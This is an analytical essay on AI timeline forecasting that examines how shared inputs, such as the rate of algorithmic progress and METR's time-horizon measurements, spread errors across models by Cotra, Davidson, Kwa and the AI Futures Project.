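Epoch AI's growth rates also moved the model's date less than simple division would. Dividing 12 orders of magnitude by the growth rate gives a date 19 years earlier at 12-fold growth a year than at 2.5-fold, but the full model's date moved by only five or six years. The model's feedback loops speed up growth near the milestone even when the starting rates are slow, and its cap on training runs, at 10% of the world's computation, holds back the fast settings. A shared input may therefore shift a detailed model's forecast only moderately, even when the input is badly wrong.

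Even so, the corrected date of late 2034 is well before the medians of the two original models, 2052 and 2043. A reader might have taken the years between those medians as the plausible range. Crox changed the rates for computation and algorithms together, so his result doesn't show how much of the shift came from algorithms.

Two modellers could adopt the same corrected rate of algorithmic progress and still disagree widely about takeoff, because different assumptions can produce that rate. Crox kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency 1.25 times, and reached threefold growth in efficiency by having research effort grow 2.4-fold a year. He could instead have left effort growing at 25% a year and assumed that each doubling of effort doubles efficiency about 4.4 times. That version would match the same trend, but software would improve much more explosively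 once AI does the research, because every gain in research effort would bring a far larger gain in efficiency.

### Other explanations for the miss

If Cotra's date was wrong mainly for some other reason, the case says less about shared growth rates. Critics have offered three other reasons.

AI development changed course in 2024, when developers began to get large gains by letting models compute for longer on each question, known as test-time computation. A critic of Alexander's article argued that this explains much of the recent speed-up and is the kind of shift Yudkowsky had warned would upset Cotra's forecast. The critic estimated that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander accepts that the trend in time horizons steepened in 2024, but thinks the effect was too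 small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude.

The dates support Alexander's explanation, because Ho and colleagues' threefold estimate for language models uses data that end in 2023, before test-time computation took off. Cotra's figure was therefore already too low. If test-time computation were worth a hundredfold increase in training computation, it would shorten the forecast by about two years at 10.7-fold annual growth, or five at 2.5-fold. Test-time computation may well explain why AI in 2026 seems ahead of even the corrected trend, but it can't account for most of the difference between 30 years and 12.

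A wrong training requirement is a more serious rival explanation. Alexander argues that the anchors hardly mattered, because the very high and very low ones cancelled out. He says Cotra's forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. He adds that the differences between the horizon anchors are small compared with 12 orders of magnitude.

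Crox's results make that hard to accept. His new requirement is 3.7 OOMs lower than Davidson's, and changing it alone moved the date by eight years, more than changing the growth rates did. Crossing 3.7 OOMs takes about nine years at 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with about three and a half at 12-fold. The requirement therefore seems minor only after someone has corrected the growth rates, which nobody had done in 2020.

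The correction to the growth rates has more support than the correction to the computation requirement. Data on training runs since 2020 show directly that computation grew faster than Davidson's model assumed. No comparable measurement shows that full automation needs 2 × 10³² FLOP, and nobody will know until someone builds such a system. The growth rates therefore seem to have been too low, and the requirement may have been too high. If it was, Cotra's and Davidson's models shared that error too.

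A third suggestion, from a reader of Alexander's article, is that social pressure had more or less settled the forecast date in advance, without any intent to deceive. On this view, if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the forecast looked respectable again. The reader noted that in 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and that she attributed the change more to reflection and discussion than to events.

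Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice, since only one suitable study existed, and that rounding its figure up instead of down would still have given a date far too late. The second claim depends on how much one rounds. Cotra roughly halved the study's rate of progress. Doubling it instead would have given a halving time of 8 months, close to the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues later estimated for language models.

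So Cotra did have room to adjust her inputs. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, and that none of them simply raised the rate for algorithms. One forecaster who reset each input in her spreadsheet to his own judgement recalled getting a median of about 2030. None of this shows that she chose her inputs to fit a date, and the reader conceded that the theory is hard to falsify. Davidson seems more likely to have deferred to earlier work, since his report published the undiscounted figure and said how far it would move the forecast, but kept Cotra's discount anyway.

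If the reader is right, replacing a bad input would do less good than it seems, because modellers could offset the change elsewhere.

### What the correction rests on

Alexander's threefold figure for algorithmic progress came from Crox, and Crox took it from Epoch AI, so the two articles count as one estimate. Alexander notes that the re-run's date of 2030 matches the general mood in 2026, but this is weak confirmation because many of the forecasts behind that mood also use Epoch AI's trends.

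The 10.7-fold growth figure is also hard to call an observation, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely. In the table, physical computation always grows 3.6-fold a year, and only the rate of algorithmic progress changes.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Source | Years to cross 12 OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1-fold | Ho's reading of Whitfill's weak evidence of bias | 20 |
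| 1.3-fold | Cotra and Davidson | 18 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' study of language models | 12 |
| 10-fold | Ho's own best guess in 2026 | 8 |

If the lowest figure were right, Cotra's 30% would have been slightly too high, and the explanation would fail. That seems unlikely, because Whitfill, Snodin and Becker inferred from METR's time horizons that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year, close to the totals from Crox and Alexander, although their work also uses Epoch AI's figures. The evidence fairly clearly shows that Cotra's figure was too low, but not by how much.

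Forecasters who replaced 1.3-fold with threefold are now relying on another shared estimate. It is based on far more data than the six image classifiers behind the earlier figure, but if Ho's newer best guess is right, these forecasters are still underestimating algorithmic progress, as Cotra and Davidson did. Crox also considered the possibility that the estimate is too high. Citing criticism that Epoch AI overestimates algorithmic progress, he cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year in his conservative scenario, which also assumes slower growth in computation and a higher training requirement. That scenario still reaches full automation in 2035, eight years before Davidson's original median.

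## Surveys and independent re-estimates of the inputs

Model builders who take a number from Cotra usually cite her, but people who repeat her date in conversation often don't. In October 2022 Sam Clarke argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that people were probably treating one another's dates as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that this would make them too confident, and that groups whose members mostly talk to each other would converge on similar dates for no good reason.

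A commenter on Clarke's post cited a rule that shows how large the effect can be. Under this rule, a listener with no other evidence multiplies her own odds by the odds another person gives. Suppose she starts at even odds that advanced AI will arrive by 2050, and three people each tell her 3 to 1. She should end at 27 to 1, or 96%, if they reached their estimates independently, but at 3 to 1, or 75%, if all three are repeating Cotra.

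Clarke wanted people to say whose forecast they were repeating, or to say, for example, that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework. Another commenter doubted that people can always tell when they are deferring. Someone who hears a date along with technical reasons for it may think she has weighed the reasons when she has mostly trusted the speaker. Clarke did not count accepting a persuasive argument as deference. The distinction matters little for shared errors, because a model builder who studies Cotra's derivation and agrees with it will repeat any mistake in it, as will one who copies the number without reading the derivation.

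### Whom forum users defer to

Clarke also surveyed 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, report that the two most common answers were the respondent's own view and Cotra, each at least twice as frequent as any answer below them. Next came Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but left the same people on top.

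Clarke and McCaffary thought some of these people's views were highly correlated, so they also counted by group. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. The first grouping seems right, because Karnofsky wrote the best-known defence of Cotra's method and Christiano supplied the summary of Grace's study that Cotra used for algorithmic progress. A respondent who named all three people would have had far fewer than three independent sources. Putting Kokotajlo in his own group is more debatable, since he had also worked with Cotra's framework, though with a much lower training requirement.

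The survey is weak evidence about anyone beyond its respondents, who chose to take part. Respondents ranked people but didn't report how much weight they gave each one, and they had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a view their own. One commenter suspected that some had claimed independent views because it sounds better. Another noted that people lower down the list may themselves defer to those at the top. Either would mean that the survey understates deference.

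### The tournament's values beside Cotra's

Asking other people to estimate Cotra's inputs themselves should be a better check than asking whom they trust. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). A few of its questions covered quantities similar to Cotra's inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared Cotra's values with the median answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each of these questions.

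| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Closer to later data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | Cotra |
| Halving time of computation prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Cotra |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Cotra |
| Doubling time of spending from then on | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | Cotra, so far |
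| Halving time from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | Superforecasters |
| Training requirement | 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, by anchor | not asked | unknown |

By 2023, chips delivered more computation per dollar than the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Cotra's original value was less accurate than the superforecasters', but her 2022 revision was more accurate. She had raised the value about tenfold to reflect a newer chip, discounts for large buyers and fuller use of the hardware.

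Epoch AI also estimated that at least one training run had cost more than $35 million by 2023. If costs then rose 3.5-fold a year, the trend on Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest run cost at least $120 million in 2024 and at least $430 million in 2025. At that rate, costs double every 6.6 months. Cotra had expected them to double about every six months until 2025 and more slowly after that. There is little data yet on the later period.

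The superforecasters did better on algorithmic progress, but their halving time of 1.6 years was still more than twice the 8.4 months that Ho and colleagues found for language models. Part of their advantage came from the wording of the question, which concerned image classifiers up to 2030. Hadshar estimated that applying Cotra's discount for transformative AI would lengthen the superforecasters' halving time to 2.7 years, well inside Cotra's range.

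The superforecasters also started from existing evidence. They were asked how far efficiency would improve over AlexNet, and several teams began with the 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown had measured. One team's extrapolation gave a 382-fold gain by 2024 and a 9,768-fold gain by 2030. Other forecasters expected a slowdown, partly because very high growth rates tend to revert to the mean. Some teams also cited Cotra's report in their written reasoning on prices and spending.

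The question on chip prices is a clearer case of one source misleading many people. Its description linked to a Wikipedia article with outdated prices, and many forecasters relied on that article alone, though they had not used one another's models. One team reported that five of its eight members had relied on faulty data. As a result, people forecast future prices worse than those chipmakers had already achieved.

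Putting the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model moves its median date from 2050 to about 2090. Their values for prices and spending add 0.11 orders of magnitude of computation a year, compared with 0.24 for Cotra's. The superforecasters also expect faster algorithmic progress, which makes up some of the difference, but only until the gains reach Cotra's cap after 16 years for the medium-horizon anchor.

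Even so, the inputs explain only part of the disagreement. With the superforecasters' values, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that training a transformative AI will be affordable by 2070. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then. (The exact figure is not very reliable, since the group gave a lower chance, 3%, to the same economic outcome by 2100.) The superforecasters presumably disagreed with Cotra about how much computation training requires, or about whether affordable computation is enough. The tournament could not determine which. Hadshar notes that the model's output is very sensitive to the training requirement.

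The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the tournament's forecasts with inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. This gives a second test of the values, but anyone who ran both models on the tournament's forecasts would make those forecasts a new shared input.

### Hobbhahn's revision

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn re-estimated the training requirement as well as the growth rates. He wrote that he had collected his disagreements with Cotra before seeing whether they made the date earlier or later, and that he would have argued for a later date if they had supported one. His best guess for the median date was about 2036, compared with about 2052 for Cotra's original model.

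Hobbhahn estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 1.3 to 1.6 years, a 1.5- to 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra's estimate was 2 to 3.5 years, or 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. Hobbhahn argued that language models were improving faster than image classifiers, and that Cotra's estimate left out compilers and other software that gets more work from the same chips. He also expected AI to speed up research on algorithms.

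But algorithms account for only part of his 16-year shift. Hobbhahn thought a transformative AI would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, 1.5 OOMs less than Cotra's central value, partly because people learn under limits on data and energy that machines don't face. This lower estimate reduces the training requirement in her neural network anchors by about 2.7 OOMs, which alone equals nearly seven years of growth at 0.4 OOMs a year. He also cut the combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors from 20% to 4%.

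Hobbhahn's estimate of algorithmic progress was closer to later data than Cotra's, although his rate, in orders of magnitude a year, was still only about half of what Ho and colleagues found. His hardware estimate was less accurate than hers. He lengthened the doubling time of price-performance from 2.5 years to 2.8, and later wrote that this was probably wrong because he had judged chips by a high-precision number format that AI developers mostly no longer use. By December 2023 his median forecast was 2030 or earlier.

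His revision depends less on Cotra's model than Davidson's inputs did, but it is not fully independent. The fast end of his range for algorithms, 1.3 years, is almost exactly the AlexNet trend without Cotra's discount. He also thanked Kokotajlo, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for feedback, so he had discussed his numbers with people who built other timeline models or measured the trends behind them. His mistake about hardware, however, did not come from Cotra, and it partly offset his other changes.

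### Errors among people who do not use the models

Most people who don't use such models also expected slow progress, which suggests that shared inputs weren't the only reason Cotra's and Davidson's dates came out late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 tournament questions that had known answers by September 2025. Four were about AI: three language benchmarks and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On these four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

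General caution about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to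 have solved such a problem in September 2026. However, forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by then.

Several of Todd's examples are mathematics and programming benchmarks, where scores tend to rise together when a better AI comes out. His long list of misses is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated misses would be. Todd also found one exception in the other direction, as events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, whose builders had their own timeline model.

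Epoch AI's review of a 2025 AI Digest survey shows more mixed results than "almost everyone" suggests. Half of the survey's 421 forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish about AI progress.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
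| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion a year |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Cotra's forecasts for the next year ranked third among them, although she had built a model with a growth rate that was far too low. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner.

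Roughly two fifths of the shortfall in the median revenue forecast came from a shared input. The survey gave all respondents a current revenue figure of $4.7 billion a year, which relied on an out-of-date figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the correct starting point at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from that starting point. The rest of the shortfall arose because forecasters didn't expect revenue to grow nearly fivefold in a year.

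Forecasters who share no numbers could still make the same error if they all tend to discount fast trends. Todd says that in early 2025 he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. Some tournament teams expected AlexNet-style gains to slow, and Cotra cut the measured rate roughly in half. Each had reasons, but all adjusted in the wrong direction. The low figure for algorithms that Davidson took from Cotra may have come partly from this habit. Replacing that figure would correct both models, but it wouldn't change how their builders treat the next surprisingly fast trend.

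Forecasts from outside the field are therefore a less independent check than their sources suggest. In 2023, someone who distrusted Cotra's date of 2050 might have averaged it with 2090, the date her model gave with the superforecasters' inputs, to get 2070. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most current forecasts in February 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so the average would have been further from them than Cotra's date alone.

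## Task-length measurements and the agreement between forecasting methods in 2026

Since 2025, forecasters have been able to start from measurements of what AI systems can do. Several forecasts now rely on time horizons measured by one organisation, METR, so a mistake in its tests could spread as Cotra's figure for algorithms did.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's procedure. The current public version of the test has 228 tasks in 79 families. Software engineers make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts to get the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI then tries every task several times, and a program scores the results.

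METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 6 and β is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. METR plots the horizons against release dates and fits a trend line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and is about four months on more recent data.

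In this example, the same curve gives an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. An AI with α at 3.6 and β at 0.6 has the same 50% horizon but an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In January, METR (2026) warned that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates. The curve has only two parameters, so an AI that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

### How the forecasts use the horizons

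AI 2027's timeline model extended METR's trend to the length of task its builders thought a superhuman coder could complete. The AI Futures Model uses its builders' guess of the horizon needed for an automated coder, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep even if that required laying off all its human software engineers. The model converts that horizon into effective compute and simulates when developers will have enough.

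A small change in the measured trend therefore moves the forecast date a lot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

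Suppose an AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 12.5 doublings, or 69 months at Kokotajlo's old rate. Reaching a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at his new rate. Most of the 25 months saved come from the faster doubling, which is at least tied to data, and the rest come from the lower target, which nobody can measure yet.

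METR's own staff have found the trend hard to extrapolate. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works there, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end, and she raised her forecast slightly in case the recent speed-up was real. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours only weeks after her prediction. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from five hours to 40 by December.

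### What holds up under reanalysis

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the human task times in METR's data. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. Adjusting for this in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but changed the time horizons themselves much more.

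The table compares these results with two others. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent time horizons, and Cotra's post gives the uncertainty for Opus 4.6. The last column converts each effect into time, assuming that horizons double every four months.

| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignoring failed human attempts | counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47% | 1.4 to 2.2 |
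| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 times, in either direction | 4.8 |
| METR's modelling mistake | recent AIs cut by up to 20% | up to 1.3 |
| Sampling error for Opus 4.6 (95% interval) | 5.3 to 66 hours | 14.6 from end to end |

Doubling times are more reliable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Only errors that grow or shrink with task length affect the slope. ErnestScribbler names one that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical engineer, so the measured horizons of the newest AIs are too low and the true trend is steeper.

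A 10% error in the doubling time adds or removes only about four months over 11 doublings. This kind of measurement error therefore matters little for a forecast that runs to the end of the decade, as long as the trend continues and the unit still means the same thing.

Nguyen and Fithian question task length as a unit for measuring AI progress, though they don't dispute the exponential growth. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with task length, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their method changed the horizons of several AIs from the GPT-4 era, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals, but barely changed those of the strongest AIs.

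Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well but human working time less well. That would matter little to someone who only wants to know whether progress is speeding up, but it matters more for the AI Futures Model, because its builders set the target in units of human work. No task in METR's public set is longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that length.

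The data don't determine the shape of the trend either. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable curves that match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that horizon curves alone also can't show how an AI's risk of failing changes as it works through a task, which would be useful to know when extrapolating to tasks that last months.

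All these reanalyses use METR's own tasks and test runs. Their agreement on the doubling time shows that it doesn't depend on METR's statistical choices, but a bias in the choice of tasks would affect all of them. METR has found similar growth in other fields. In an exchange at the news site Transformer, a critic of the chart replied that those other benchmarks have "too many correlated sources of error" to count as confirmation. The critic argued that annotators often guessed the task times, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train their systems to do well on all of them. The last point seems the most serious, because such training raises scores on all the benchmarks together.

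### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Data from real work give a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents, AIs that write and run code on their own, are changing the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

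*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons for work inside AI companies with benchmark-based estimates. At 80% success, METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google staff's work, as reported in the documentation for a Gemini 4 model. The AI 2027 scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as either company's. The METR-style estimates were converted from another index of AI ability, which adds some error.

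A fixed gap would only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at METR's recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

OpenAI's two bands of tasks suggest that the growth of the time horizon depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's type of curve to them gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two bands are very little evidence, and the 80% figures lie far outside them, but the pattern fits Naam's finding that agents got much better at long tasks and only slightly more reliable at short ones. This is a problem for the AI Futures Model, which sets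 its requirement at an 80% success rate.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, while a request from a colleague often has neither. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

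METR has begun to test AIs on longer, messier and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). When AIs designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer systems as borderline above its bar for such work, and systems from a year earlier as clearly below it. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

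### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR led the original work on time horizons, but he left them out of the timeline model he built in February 2026 because he thought the AI Futures Model depended on them too heavily. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. He inferred from this that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications".

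Two equations do most of the work:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human research labour, C is computation and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As in Davidson's simplified example, people move to the tasks that AI has not automated, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets a hundred times as much labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computation contribute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises from there.

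Kwa found that the date depends mainly on β and v. Across his wide range for v, getting from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 3 and 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold. At those rates, without any speed-up from automation, this stretch would last between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

Kwa assumed that AI never automates all research, ruled out faster-than-exponential growth in ability, and treated labour and computation as easier to substitute for each other than the AI Futures Model does. The result was still close to the AI Futures Model's date for a superhuman coder, the end of 2031. A date around then apparently doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model's 25 extra parameters.

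The agreement between methods is much weaker evidence about the inputs. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model, discussed at least one of its assumptions with Lifland, and took many of his values, including the later path of computation, from it or from other timeline models. He names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of two key uncertainties but lists the fivefold rate as a single value, so his simulations would not show what happens if it is wrong. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

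Kwa's reason for avoiding time horizons is the best evidence that models can share nearly everything and still disagree. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Such a range is unsurprising because small changes in doubling time compound. Eleven doublings of four months each take 44 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 27 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 74. All three forecasts could use the same tasks, measured horizons and present doubling time. Moss's four curves imply that METR's data are not enough to pick one of them, so the modeller has to choose. When two people using this model get similar dates, some of the agreement must come from similar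 choices about how the doubling time will change.

### Three methods that agreed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and the other from the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods had given him "basically the same answer, independently", which made him somewhat more confident in his forecast.

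The uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these guesses, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

None of the three numbers is firmly measured. For present uplift, Kokotajlo considered METR's trials with open-source developers. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, or uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but could not rule out a slowdown in either group. METR thought these estimates were probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average uplift of 4. In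 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety group Redwood Research asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

| Present uplift | Automated coder, with Kokotajlo's other guesses |
| --- | --- |
| 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo chose the values for all three methods himself, relying partly on the same colleagues. One of his reasons for an uplift of 2 was a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt. After a correction, Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of 3.5 months, but he lengthened it to 5 months because Greenblatt and Lifland thought growth was slower.

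The three methods also share the model's path for future computation and one scale of ability. The project converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, and put the leading AI's gain at 15 points a year. Suppose the three methods place the automated coder 25, 30 and 35 points away. At that pace, their dates are 20, 24 and 28 months ahead and appear to agree well. If progress is 1.7 times as fast, the dates become 12, 14 and 16 months, all earlier than the original range. In the real model, progress speeds up as AI automates research, but all three methods use the same equations for that speedup.

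Kokotajlo had some reason for extra confidence, though. Timed software tasks, staff surveys and company accounts are different kinds of data, and nothing in the model forces them to agree. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give, and the project's members tried not to look at results while choosing values, with one exception for Lifland. They acknowledged that their existing views might still have influenced their choices. Someone who already expects automated coding in 2028 will probably find a required uplift of 20 more natural than one of 500.

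Kokotajlo then added a fourth comparison. If events continued at 75% of the pace in AI 2027, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% of the pace it would arrive in early 2028. He called this convergence interesting as well, but he had co-written the scenario.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided new evidence about a quantity that all three methods relied on. It was based on eleven weeks inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024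 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. That figure can be roughly reproduced from METR's benchmark result of 1.9, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In August the project had judged that events were running behind AI 2027, but on this measure they were now five months ahead of it.

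A well-calibrated forecaster will see a result this unlikely about once in 25 forecasts, and the AI Futures Project forecasts many quantities. The other members' distributions missed too, but they came from the same model, so together the misses provide little more evidence than a single miss. On these facts alone, the misses could be bad luck.

However, people outside the project had also expected a small effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a sensible argument for such low numbers. It puts the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 but the overall speed-up at only 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input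 to better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of progress.

If METR is right, at least one error spread from one forecaster to another. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for Greenblatt's view that growth was slower. With the 3.5 months from the surveys, his simple calculation would have given about November 2027 instead of May 2028. Deferring to a well-informed colleague was reasonable, but both forecasters now appear to have underestimated how fast uplift was growing.

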